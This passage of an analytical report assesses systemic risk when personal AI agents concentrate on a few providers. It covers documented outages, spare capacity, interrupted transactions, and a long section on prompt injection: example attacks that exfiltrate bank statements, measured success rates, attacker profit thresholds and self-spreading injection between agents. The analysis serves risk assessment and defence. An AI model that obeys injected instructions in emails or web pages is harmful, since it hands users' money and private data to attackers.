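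Recovery from the CrowdStrike outage was slow because of the number of crashed computers, while much of the delay at AWS and Cloudflare came from overload. When DynamoDB came back, AWS's management system had to renew its links with all the physical servers in the region that had lost them. There were so many that renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue, making it longer. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers eventually emptied the queues by limiting incoming work and restarting the machines that ran the management system.

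That caused another backlog, this time in sending network settings to new virtual computers. The computers could start, but their settings arrived late, so automatic health checks found them faulty, removed them from service and put them back when a later check succeeded. The constantly changing results slowed the health checks, and an automatic failover then took working capacity away from some customers. Engineers turned the failover off at 9:36 a.m., about seven hours after they had fixed the address.

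Cloudflare had a smaller version of the problem. Customers had been unable to log in to its control panel, and once the correct list was in place, the backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed the panel for most of an hour.

The ESMA model in the previous section uses a single repair time for an outage. These cases suggest that repair time depends partly on how many machines and people are waiting when the service returns, so a larger provider could take longer to recover from the same fault. Three cases are too few to establish this, and these three became famous because they were bad.

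AWS and Cloudflare did not say how many customers were affected, and none of the post-mortems includes an estimate of what customers lost. They therefore can't be used to estimate how losses grow with the size of an outage, which the previous section's comparison of one provider with four depends on.

### The same steps at OpenAI

OpenAI published write-ups of at least four incidents in July 2026. The incidents came before Dots launched in September, but they affected logins, connectors and other components that an agent needs.

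On 14 July, a change to how OpenAI routes web traffic sent far too much of it to a small part of the company's available capacity. OpenAI (2026) reported that some people couldn't load ChatGPT, start a session or sign in for about 40 minutes, although the company had enough servers elsewhere. Existing safeguards didn't stop the change, but service recovered within about a minute after engineers reversed it.

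The incident of 19 July was more like the one at AWS. OpenAI (2026) reported that it began when maintenance by a cloud company took offline one regional copy of a database used by OpenAI's identity service. The remaining copies in the region couldn't carry the full load, and requests to them slowed down or failed. OpenAI's systems normally store recent database results in a temporary cache to avoid repeat requests. As requests failed, the cache became less useful and more work fell on other services. The automatic failover moved too little traffic to other regions, so protective controls began to reject requests. After about 40 minutes, engineers began to move the traffic by hand, and full service returned about 20 minutes later.

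The 19 July incident also disrupted Work Mode and the connectors that link ChatGPT to outside services. A loss of database capacity in one region can therefore stop an agent from reading a user's email even when the model and the email service are both working.

On 23 July, a cloud company's maintenance system mistakenly removed network routes. After the company restored them, its automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which try to swamp a service with traffic, began to drop OpenAI's legitimate traffic. The disruption lasted from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time (OpenAI, 2026). Two days later, engineers restored service by withdrawing a faulty configuration, but an automated system reinstalled it about an hour and a half later (OpenAI, 2026).

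Two incidents show how products with separate names can fail together, and how users' software can add to the load. On 2 June, one internal service made so many connections to a shared system that ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's service for outside developers all had problems. OpenAI (2026) found that Codex had wrongly shown customers a message that they had sent too many requests. An agent that received this message might reasonably wait and retry when it should switch to a backup. On 3 February, a faulty configuration that had passed internal tests broke logins. Users' apps kept retrying, and OpenAI (2026) reported that the extra traffic slowed recovery in one region, which took about two hours longer than the others. People on the Free and Go plans had the most trouble at the peak.

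The four July incidents lasted almost ten hours in total, or 1.3% of the month. A typical user was without service for less time than that, since each incident affected only some users. But if partial outages count as failures, the 0.1% failure rate in the previous section's examples looks optimistic for a provider in 2026.

### 3 September 2026

Failures at one provider would matter less if users could move to another. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble at the same time. The times below are Pacific. The start times of the Grok and ChatGPT incidents come from the companies, and the other times come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

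| Service | Trouble began | Resolved | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 a.m. | 9:15 a.m. | A "routing error" |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident logs for the news site eWeek and counted 93 minutes in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems. The overlap was probably shorter for many users. OpenAI had a fix for its routing error in place by 8:17 a.m., after 34 minutes, though it recorded more errors later (Xinhua, *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*, 2026). At 8:25 a.m., Anthropic posted that only two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, were still affected, according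 to the copy of its log in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching incident in Google's service history.

Nobody has established a common cause. AWS, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud failures that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were normal. The best lead is SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", the companies that rent its computers, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) pointed out that it wasn't clear which partners had problems.

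Anthropic is one of those customers. It announced an agreement to use all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 300 megawatts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) places Colossus 1 in Memphis and dates the deal to May. A failure there could therefore have affected Claude, and the two outages began only seven minutes apart. But SpaceXAI didn't specify which of its buildings failed, Anthropic didn't connect its outage to Memphis, and Claude also runs on other companies' infrastructure. Grok may not use Colossus 1 at all. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Elon Musk said that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to another site, Colossus 2, before it leased out the first, but that doesn't establish where Grok runs when it answers users.

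OpenAI's problems began 80 minutes after Claude's, and some people on X suggested that users of the other two services had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. That is possible, but nobody has published traffic figures to support it. The 14 July incident also shows that OpenAI can have a routing failure without an influx of users from rival services.

OpenAI's July record can be used to estimate roughly how likely a coincidence would be. OpenAI had four incidents in 31 days, or one every 186 hours, and they lasted about 2.4 hours on average. Claude and Grok had problems at the same time for about 2.8 hours. An unrelated OpenAI incident would overlap with that window if it began within a 5.2-hour span, and the chance of that is about 3%. If all three failures were unrelated and the other companies have incidents as often as OpenAI, the chance that any given outage at one company overlaps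 with outages at both of the others is below one in a thousand.

These odds make a link between the Claude and Grok outages more plausible but don't prove one. Outages probably cluster in American working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers make changes, so the true chance of a coincidence is higher. There are also many outages in a year, and people notice only the ones that coincide. The episode is weak evidence for a shared component until the companies publish more about the causes. It is still good evidence that a backup with a rival provider can be unavailable when it is needed.

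### Where displaced users would go

Even if providers fail independently, the remaining providers need enough spare capacity to serve users who switch to them. If a provider with 60% of all agents goes down and all its users switch, the providers that normally serve 40% of demand must serve all of it, which is 2.5 times their usual load. With capacity 25% above their usual load, they can serve half of total demand (0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5).

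When a provider with share s of the total load fails and all its users switch to other providers, the load on those providers rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). To serve everyone, they need spare capacity equal to s/(1 − s) of their normal load.

| Share of the failed provider | Load on the others | Demand served with 25% spare | Spare capacity needed to serve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times normal | 100% | 11% |
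| 20% | 1.25 times normal | 100% | 25% |
| 40% | 1.7 times normal | 75% | 67% |
| 60% | 2.5 times normal | 50% | 150% |
| 80% | 5 times normal | 25% | 400% |

With 25% spare capacity, the market can absorb the loss of any provider with up to a fifth of agents. If a larger provider fails, the effect depends heavily on how the surviving providers ration their capacity. When a provider with 60% of agents fails, survivors that serve their own customers first have room for one in six of the displaced users. If they treat all requests alike, half of their own customers' requests fail too, so the outage spreads to providers whose own systems are working.

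A second agent on another provider therefore helps each person who keeps one, but it becomes less useful as more people do the same. If only 10% of the failed provider's users had an account elsewhere, the other providers could serve all of them.

Retries add to the load. Suppose that half of all tasks can't get through and that each agent tries up to four times before giving up. The surviving providers then receive nearly eight times their normal traffic instead of 2.5 times. They could still serve half of the tasks if rejecting requests took no work, but it takes some, so they would serve fewer.

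The 25% figure is an example, and real spare capacity may be smaller. AI chips are expensive, and providers have had trouble meeting even ordinary demand. Anthropic lowered usage limits for some Claude Code customers at peak hours until it announced the Memphis deal, which suggests that it had little spare capacity at those hours. OpenAI at first limited Dots to its Pro plan, partly because they need so much computing power. On the other hand, providers would have more idle capacity during an outage at 3 a.m. than during one at noon, and they could make room by pausing less urgent work or moving users to smaller models.

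Even with enough capacity, a second agent may not be able to do the job. Ticong recommends that companies test their backups by removing the main model from a task and checking that staff can finish without asking for new access or rebuilding the context. Most personal users would probably fail this test because their second agent wouldn't have the first one's memory, its permission to use the airline account or any record of what it had already done.

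### What happens to a task in progress

Personal agents run tasks while their users are asleep or at work, so an outage can interrupt a task that nobody is watching. The post-mortems document parts of this problem for other kinds of software, but none describes what happens to a personal agent's task during an outage.

| Effect | What operators have documented | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Half-finished transactions | AWS: data systems stuck partway through a change | Bookings and purchases left incomplete |
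| Missed deadlines | AWS: queued work finished hours late | Late work that is useless to an agent's user |
| Repeated payments | Cloudflare and OpenAI: users or their software retried in large numbers | Agents that pay twice |
| Surge on return | AWS and Cloudflare: backlogs that overloaded recovering systems | The same surge from personal agents |
| Users who can't take over | Nothing in these post-mortems | The whole effect |

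A half-finished transaction does the most harm when its steps depend on each other. In the example of the cancelled flight, the agent might give up the passenger's seat on a later flight to book an earlier one. If the model stops responding between the two steps, the passenger has neither seat. If the agent booked the earlier flight first, the same interruption would leave the passenger with both seats, which costs money but is easier to fix. The order of the steps matters only if something interrupts them, so designers could easily overlook it in testing.

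An agent may pay twice for the same order if its connection drops before the shop confirms the payment. If the agent has asked the shop to charge £200, for example, the shop may have taken the money or may never have received the request. Sending the request again risks a second charge, but if the agent doesn't resend it, the order may not exist. The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique number that the agent attaches to every attempt at the same purchase. A shop that receives the same number twice ignores the second request. Muse's single-use cards give similar protection, since a second charge would need a new card.

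Neither protection covers a switch to another provider. A backup agent would create a new key or a new card because it has no record of the first attempt. The user might also pay by hand in the meantime. Failover can therefore duplicate an interrupted purchase unless the agent or user first checks with the shop.

The longer an outage lasts, the more deadlines agents can miss. If ten million agents each have one deadline a week, spread evenly through the week, about 179,000 deadlines fall within a three-hour outage and about 865,000 within one as long as AWS's. These are upper limits on missed deadlines, since many of the tasks would already be done. An agent that finished everything a day early would miss none of the deadlines that fell during the outage, while one that waited until the last hour for the best price would miss most of them.

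When service returns, the postponed tasks compete with new ones. A provider with 25% spare capacity that has been down for three hours needs about twelve more hours to clear the backlog, if users still want everything done. The provider can shorten the wait for urgent tasks by running them first, but it needs to know which ones are urgent. The airlines and banks that the agents contact get the same surge, and they may have less spare capacity than the provider.

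Some tasks won't restart after an outage until the user steps in. After the incident of 3 September, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex remotely might have to pair their phones with it again. That takes a minute once the user notices the problem, but a personal agent that lost its link to a bank account overnight might do nothing until its user noticed an unpaid bill.

The user's ability to take over during an outage is the hardest effect to judge. Someone who has let an agent handle travel for three years may not remember how to change a booking. Missing information is probably a bigger obstacle than lost skill. The user may not know which hotel the agent chose, what refund it negotiated or which password it created for the site. These details may be stored in the agent's memory, which the user can't access during the outage. This is still speculative, because the main personal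 agents have been on sale for only a few months and almost all their users booked their own travel until recently.

People who do take over may create new problems by improvising. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services and whether there was a plan to undo temporary changes. The questions don't show how often this happened. Similarly, a personal user might give an unfamiliar agent full access to email and a bank account during an outage, then forget to revoke it.

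### The case that short outages are tolerable

Most errands, such as booking a restaurant, ordering groceries or replying to a plumber, can wait a few hours with little loss, and OpenAI's shorter incidents in July lasted less than an hour. Agents are also available much more of the time than human assistants. An assistant who works 40 hours a week is unavailable for the other 128, while an agent that was down as often as some part of OpenAI's service was in July would be unavailable for about two hours a week. People also coped with the AWS and Cloudflare failures, both of which affected far more of daily life than personal agents did in 2026.

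An agent that is down is fairly safe compared with one that is working badly. It can leave a purchase half done, but it can't start sending money to a thief, and its user can usually tell that something is wrong. An outage also normally ends without any action by the user, unlike a provider's deliberate withdrawal of access. If a provider has to choose between shutting down all its agents for two hours and letting them run with a faulty safety filter, the shutdown will often do less harm.

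This argument is convincing for present uses. With so few users, a three-hour failure would annoy people and cost some of them real money, but it wouldn't stop airlines or banks from working.

Outages become harder to tolerate if the alternatives to agents disappear. An airline whose customers nearly all use agents has little reason to keep paying for a large call centre, and it might keep only enough staff for a normal day. A three-hour outage would then leave millions of people with no other way to rebook, even if the provider had become more reliable. A small local model that could handle urgent tasks would help, as would an agent that kept a plain list of bookings and deadlines on the user's phone. Without a backup like these, the longest outage people can tolerate will get shorter as they rely more on agents.

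The CrowdStrike case also shows that an outage can last much longer than the fault that caused it. The faulty file was available for 78 minutes, but repairs went on for days because the damage was on customers' own machines. Most of a cloud-based agent runs on the provider's computers, where engineers can repair it centrally. But if a bad update erased the agents' memories or cancelled their permissions, each user would have to restore them one account at a time.

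## One vulnerability in every agent

The failures in the previous section were accidents, but an attacker looks for a weakness that many agents share and chooses when to use it. Security researchers have argued since 2003 about how much shared software helps attackers. Their example was Microsoft Windows, but much of what both sides said also applies to personal agents.

### The argument over Windows

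A software monoculture is a population of computers that run the same software and so share its weaknesses. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that Windows had created one, citing an estimate that it made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the US in 2002. A trade association that had warned about Microsoft during its antitrust case published the paper.

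The paper's main argument is that a spare computer protects against a random fault, such as a broken disk, but not against an attack that spreads from machine to machine, because the spare has the same flaw. Geer and colleagues concluded that only running different kinds of software would limit such attacks. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

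Their evidence included worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that after Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003, the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. But those computers numbered only about 75,000, according to Route Fifty's *Sapphire signals a new type of threat, experts say* (2003), because Slammer needed a flaw in one Microsoft database program, and most Windows computers didn't have that program. Windows' market share was therefore a poor measure of exposure to Slammer.

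Bruce Schneier, one of the paper's seven authors, still thought monocultures dangerous in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), but he listed three flaws in the argument. First, computers with the same operating system differ in other ways, such as their firewalls and antivirus software, so the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, and experts can protect one system better than ordinary administrators can protect two. Third, two systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and an attacker may be able to enter a mixed network through its weakest system.

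The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put almost identical software on its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Fred Schneider, 2008) reports the conclusions of a workshop on the plan. The workshop sorted attacks into three kinds, and the last column of the table adds a likely equivalent for personal agents.

| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of a shared design | Equivalent for agents |
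|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in setting up a system | Helps, because experts can set up one version carefully | A user gives an agent more access than it needs |
| Technology | Flaws in the software | Hurts, because one attack works everywhere | Prompt injection, or a way past a safety filter |
| Trust | Systems that trust each other too much | Helps somewhat, because a mixed group gives attackers more ways in | One agent acts on a request from another that an attacker controls |

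The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead because it believed configuration attacks were the most common kind, although it had no data to confirm this. It also recommended artificial diversity, in which software randomly rearranges each computer's memory so that an attack built for one copy usually fails on another. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defended the same combination. Microsoft had already announced a form of artificial diversity for Windows Vista, which Geer took as vindication.

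### What carries over to agents

Schneier's point about variety is weaker for agents that run in the cloud. Two Windows computers might have different firewalls, but two agents from one provider normally have the same filters. Those agents still differ in their memories, permissions and tasks, and a model may not respond to the same text the same way twice. An attack that works on one agent will therefore fail on some others, though probably for fewer reasons than in Schneier's example.

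The weakest-link objection applies more to an individual user than to the whole population. If half of all users have a Muse and half have a Dot, an attack that works only on Muse can reach at most half of them, so diversity across users can reduce systemic risk. But a user who gives both agents access to the same bank account is at greater risk, because a thief can use whichever agent is easier to fool.

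Artificial diversity is harder to transfer to AI agents. Rearranging a computer's memory defeats attacks that depend on where the software stores something, but prompt injection depends on what words mean, which is the same wherever they are stored. The Air Force workshop similarly concluded in 2007 that this kind of diversity can't stop attacks that misuse an interface's intended features.

### How prompt injection works

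Prompt injection works because a model reads everything, from its standing instructions to a stranger's email, as one text. The model has to work out which parts are instructions from someone entitled to give them, and the attacker tries to make it mistake the attacker's text for such instructions.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares prompt injection to phishing. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to find an apartment, and hidden text in a listing leads the agent to recommend that listing regardless of what the user asked for. The user might never notice the attack, because the recommendation is still plausible. In another example, a user asks an agent to answer the night's emails, and one of the emails leads it to find bank statements and send them to the attacker.

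Providers train models to resist such instructions and use separate monitors to look for attacks. They also limit what a fooled agent can do, for example by asking the user to approve a purchase. None of these defences is complete. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

### Measured success rates

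Developers publish test results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported large gains over the previous model, Opus 4.8, in coding, computer use and browsing.

One of the tests behind that claim came from Anthropic, the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to TechFeed, it uses 1,130 broadly applicable attacks in 28 scenarios. The scenarios cover coding, using software tools and controlling a computer through its screen. Anthropic replaced an older test because that test's attacks almost never worked on Claude any more.

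VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had professional attackers try to hijack Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments it had kept out of the model's training. According to The Decoder, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios.

The table includes older models and harder tests to show how much the results vary. Only the two rows that share a test can be used to measure progress from one model to the next, because the others use different attacks.

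| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Success within several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, 28-scenario test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Opus 4.8, 28-scenario test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Opus 4.8, coding, attacker that adapts | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | |
| Opus 4.6, control through the screen | 17.8% without safeguards | 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% within 100 |

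The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, which also reported that the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. This suggests that an agent's permissions and surroundings can matter as much as its model. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

The Opus 5 rates may already be out of date. Anthropic has released newer models since July, and the system card for its November models, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also covers prompt injection. All these results are for Claude, not Muse, Dots or Spark.

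### From a small rate to a large number

If 50 million agents each read one malicious message and the attack succeeds 0.2% of the time, the attacker gains control of about 100,000 agents. If each agent reads 15 such messages and 2.0% of agents are compromised by at least one of them, the attacker gains control of about a million.

Even if an agent resists every attack in a test, attackers could still hijack many agents when millions are in use. When no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, the usual statistical bound (at 95% confidence) is that attackers of the same skill would succeed in at most 2.3% of similar scenarios. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of this size can't show that. At a 2.3% success rate, attackers who targeted each of 50 million agents once would hijack more than a million of them.

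These counts depend on how the successes are spread across the attacks. A rate of 0.2% could mean that every attack has a small chance of working on any agent, or that about 2 of the 1,130 attacks always work and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who knew which two worked would control all the agents that read them, instead of one in 500.

The results for repeated attempts suggest that reality is somewhere between these extremes. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed against Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. Evidently, some combinations of attack and scenario are much less likely to succeed than others. Attackers can find the easy combinations in advance by subscribing to the same agent as their victims and practising on it.

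OpenAI says its monitors can also catch people who use its platform to develop attacks, before they use the attacks on anyone. A provider that hosts most agents would see more of these attempts than a small one. But attackers can avoid this monitoring by developing attacks on open-weight models they run themselves, if those attacks also work on commercial models.

### The attacker's sum

Finding a reliable attack takes time and money, so a thief needs enough victims to make it worthwhile. Suppose an exploit (a tested method for using a weakness) costs $1 million to find, works on 1% of the agents it reaches, and brings in $5 per success. The expected income is 5 cents per agent reached, so the exploit is profitable only if it can reach more than 20 million agents.

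Concentration can make an attack profitable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack costs $1 million and brings in an average of five cents per agent. If one provider hosts 50 million agents, the attack brings in $2.5 million, for a profit of $1.5 million. If four providers host 12.5 million agents each, an exploit that works on only one provider's agents brings in $625,000 and loses $375,000.

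The attacker can also try the exploit on the other three providers' agents. Transfer is the success rate on those agents divided by the success rate on the original target. At 100% transfer, the other 37.5 million agents would bring in another $1.875 million. The attacker needs $375,000 more to break even, a fifth of that, so the attack is profitable if transfer is above 20%.

| Equal providers | Agents at each | Transfer above which the attack pays |
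|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million | None needed |
| 2 | 25 million | None needed |
| 3 | 16.7 million | 10% |
| 4 | 12.5 million | 20% |
| 10 | 5 million | 33% |
| Very many | Very few | 40% |

With two providers, each is large enough to be worth attacking alone, so a 50% cap like the one Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems would not deter this thief. If transfer is above 40%, no number of providers would deter the thief. Transfer limits the benefit of adding providers, just as correlated failures did in the outage calculation.

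The 20 million threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If each success brought in $50, or the exploit cost $100,000, the threshold would fall to 2 million agents. Muse alone had more weekly users than that by October 2026. Under either assumption, splitting 50 million agents among four providers would not deter the thief. With the original numbers, an attack on Muse's 3 million weekly users would bring in about $150,000 and lose most of the money spent on it.

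That may help explain why prompt injection attacks were still rare in November 2025, when OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers". Personal agents had few users then, and those users had little reason to trust them with much money. The rarity of attacks in that period is therefore poor evidence of how common they would be in a market with 50 million agents.

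### How well attacks transfer

The published success rates give only indirect evidence about transfer. The Gray Swan test runs the same library of attacks on every model. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 2.0% on Opus 5. If every attack that worked on Opus 5 also worked on Opus 4.8, then about 36% of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8 transferred to Opus 5 (2.0/5.5). That is the upper limit, and the lower limit is zero, so the range includes the 20% at which the four-provider attack becomes worthwhile.

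Transfer in the other direction could be much higher, since every attack that worked on Opus 5 might also work on its predecessor. An attacker who beats the best-defended model first may find the others easier. The gaps between companies can be large. The Decoder reported that attacks in the test of Opus 4.5 had success rates of up to 92% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

Attacks may transfer substantially between companies, because the companies' models are trained on similar data and all receive both instructions and outside material in ordinary language. But an attack also has to get past each provider's filters and fit the tools its agents have. A direct test would take attacks that worked on one company's finished product and run them unchanged on another's. Results for bare models could overstate transfer because they leave out the filters.

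### When attackers choose their targets

An attacker can choose among targets as well as whether to attack at all. In their attacker model, Nagaraj and Lee compare attacking a component shared by a whole fleet of agents with attacking a single target elsewhere. Only the gain from the shared component grows with the number of agents, so it becomes the better target once the fleet passes a certain size.

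For example, suppose the thief could defraud one company for a profit of $250,000. The attack on agents must then earn that much after covering its $1 million cost, which raises the threshold from 20 million agents to 25 million. A large attack also attracts more police attention. If the thief counts the extra risk of punishment as a $500,000 cost, the threshold rises to 35 million. A provider can raise it further by making the exploit more expensive to find.

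An attacker who wants disruption instead of money, such as a hostile state, may care little about these costs. Nagaraj and Lee argue that most recorded attacks come from criminals who prefer easy targets, so the record contains little information about the rare attacker who wants to harm everyone. They conclude that regulators should base stress tests on imagined scenarios instead of past incidents. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a lack of major incidents as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show how likely the rare attack is, and the model doesn't estimate that likelihood.

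When failures are accidental and each user's loss is separate, dividing agents among more providers leaves the expected harm unchanged. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, dividing them can reduce the harm because attackers put more effort into bigger targets. The probability of a successful attack rises in proportion to the number of agents, and so does the harm from success. Doubling the number of agents therefore quadruples the expected harm until the probability reaches its maximum. Four equal providers would together suffer a quarter of the expected harm of one large provider, if an attack on one didn't work on the others and each was as hard to attack as the large provider.

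The last condition is doubtful, because a large provider can afford better security. In the model, if the cost of a successful attack grew as fast as the fleet, the probability of attack would stay the same, and splitting the fleet would no longer help. Concentration is therefore more dangerous if the provider keeps its security spending fixed than if it spends more as it gains users.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that better monitoring can make the worst attacks more common. Suppose an attacker splits a fixed amount of effort between detectable and undetectable attacks, which initially yield equal returns, and monitoring then halves the return on detectable ones. Under one form of diminishing returns that their model allows, the share of effort spent on undetectable attacks rises from 50% to 80% and the harm from them rises by about 26%, although total harm falls by about 21%.

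Monitoring would still be worthwhile in this example unless the undetectable harm was much harder to repair. The result also assumes that attackers never give up. Thieves who earn less from agents might go back to stealing card numbers, and then both kinds of harm could fall.

### Spread from agent to agent

An attack that spreads from agent to agent needs very little money to reach many users, because the victims distribute it. If it works on only one model, the earlier arithmetic of contagion gains a third factor, and the expected number of new victims from each compromised agent is

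contacts × chance of success × share of contacts on the same model

As before, a large outbreak is possible only if this number is above 1.

If each agent writes to 20 others and an attack works 10% of the time on agents with the same model, a compromised agent whose provider has a 60% share will compromise an average of 20 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.2 others, so the attack can spread widely. At a 40% share, the average is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. The critical share in this case is 50%, but it would be 20% if each agent wrote to 50 others.

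At a reproduction number of 1.2, a large outbreak would reach about 31% of the agents on the vulnerable model, or 19% of all agents. An outbreak that began with one randomly chosen vulnerable agent would die out early about 69% of the time. If an attacker started with 20 such agents, the chance of a large outbreak would be above 99%.

An attacker could also push the 40% case over the threshold by raising the success rate from 10% to just above 12.5%, or by achieving more than about 17% transfer to other models. Nagaraj and Lee therefore trust limits on contact more than model diversity against deliberate outbreaks. They add that separate groups of agents should have separate logins and suppliers, because otherwise one stolen credential may let the attacker into every group.

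The speed of an outbreak depends on how soon agents read their messages. If each victim compromises two others, a single round produces a million new victims after about 20 rounds. That takes 20 minutes if agents handle messages within a minute, or 20 hours if they check once an hour. If each victim compromises an average of 1.2 others, reaching a million new victims in a round takes about 76 rounds.

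The same calculation overstates the danger when agents rarely contact strangers or when users approve outgoing mail. The model also assumes that contacts are random, but real friends and colleagues form clusters, so a compromised agent often writes to agents that have already received the message. Nagaraj and Lee tested their formulas on simulated networks, not on language models that read and forward messages. Their results show which quantities to measure, but not whether a self-spreading injection could keep working after being copied dozens of times.

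### Connectors and the provider itself

An attacker who controls a connector may not need to fool any model. An email connector, for instance, may already have permission to read the user's mail. Attackers who took over the company that maintains it, or slipped their own code into an update, could use that permission directly. They could also insert instructions into the results the connector returns to the agent.

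This case is much more profitable for the attacker. If the attack still costs $1 million and gains $5 per compromised agent, but succeeds on every agent instead of 1%, it needs only 200,000 agents to break even. Attacking a connector used by 10% of 50 million agents would bring in $25 million. Splitting those agents among four model providers would make no difference if all four used the connector.

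Even connectors from different companies can share a weakness if they follow the same technical standard. The Air Force workshop called standards a form of monoculture and warned especially about those that let systems download and run code. Add-ons for agents raise the same problem, because installing one lets someone else's code or instructions into the agent. A provider can inspect the add-ons in its own store, but if it misses a malicious one, it misses it for every user.

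The software that separates users, such as the virtual machines that Muse runs on, can also be a shared target. The workshop warned that an attacker who takes over the program that manages a server's virtual machines can control all of them. The number of users affected would depend on how many virtual machines share a server and whether other servers have the same flaw.

In the most extreme case, an attacker compromises the provider itself. An attacker who could change the standing instructions could redirect every agent in a product without sending any messages, and one who controlled the login service might be able to unlock users' accounts. The attacker could also turn off the monitors or change what users see when an agent asks for approval. Even protections outside the provider would be less reliable. For example, Muse's single-use cards limit what a thief could take from one purchase,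 but a user might approve a false purchase if the request looked normal.

An attack that took $5 from each of 50 million agents would yield $250 million. But providers are much harder to attack than most connectors, and a thief would have trouble collecting that much before banks noticed. A state that wanted information could instead copy the agents' memories and leave the accounts alone, which would be less conspicuous, and no one could make the information private again.

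### Can one provider fix every agent in time?

The best argument for a single large provider is that it can repair all its agents at once. Geer and colleagues noted that the fix for the flaw Slammer used was six months old when the worm appeared, but many owners had not installed it. Microsoft was issuing a patch about every six days, home users often didn't understand the patches, and operators of critical systems feared that a patch would break something. Users of a cloud-based agent don't have to install anything. OpenAI says it can update its monitors quickly to block newly discovered attacks.

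This can make slow attacks unprofitable. Suppose the thief plants malicious text on websites that 50 million agents visit evenly over ten days, and the provider blocks it after six hours. Only 1.25 million agents read the text in time, and the thief earns 5 cents from each, or $62,500, on an exploit that cost $1 million. The thief would need a fleet of 800 million agents to break even.

A fix within hours is much less useful if the attacker sends every message at once and the agents read them within minutes. Paxson, Savage and colleagues concluded that Slammer spread too fast for any human response. CITP's commentary on their findings, *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm*, argued that only a widespread automatic shutdown could have stopped it. Nobody could order one for computers that belonged to thousands of organisations. A provider could order one for all its agents, or could block only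 outgoing messages and payments while its engineers investigated.

An attacker who learned how to trigger an automatic shutdown could cause an outage for everyone. A rushed filter update can also cause an outage with no attacker involved, as happened in the CrowdStrike case. Both measures are usually still preferable to letting a theft continue.

The provider also has to notice the attack before it can respond, and the time in the example above runs from the start of the attack. A fraud that takes $5 from one user in a hundred may look like ordinary shopping for weeks. Once the provider finds it, a new filter may block the known wording but leave the model vulnerable to other versions until the provider retrains it. Neither the filter nor retraining recovers bank statements that the agents have already sent.

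Central repair therefore works best against attacks that spread slowly and leave obvious traces. It also covers only the components the provider controls. If the flaw is in an outside connector, the provider can disconnect it at once but must wait for another company to fix it. People who run their own agents with OpenClaw may have to install updates themselves, as Windows users did in 2003.

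## How alike the decisions of agents on one model are

An attack on a shared weakness works because many agents respond to the same text in the same way. Agents may also respond alike to ordinary requests. For example, after a storm grounds a hundred flights, the last seats on the 7 a.m. departure fill faster if most of the passengers' agents try to book that flight.

Researchers can compare different models on the same question, copies of one model on the same question, or copies of one model that serve different users, each with their own calendar, budget and travel history. People often confuse these comparisons. The third applies to personal agents on one provider's model, but very little of the evidence is about it. Sending one question to many models is much easier than collecting many people's private data.

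### Different models, same mistakes

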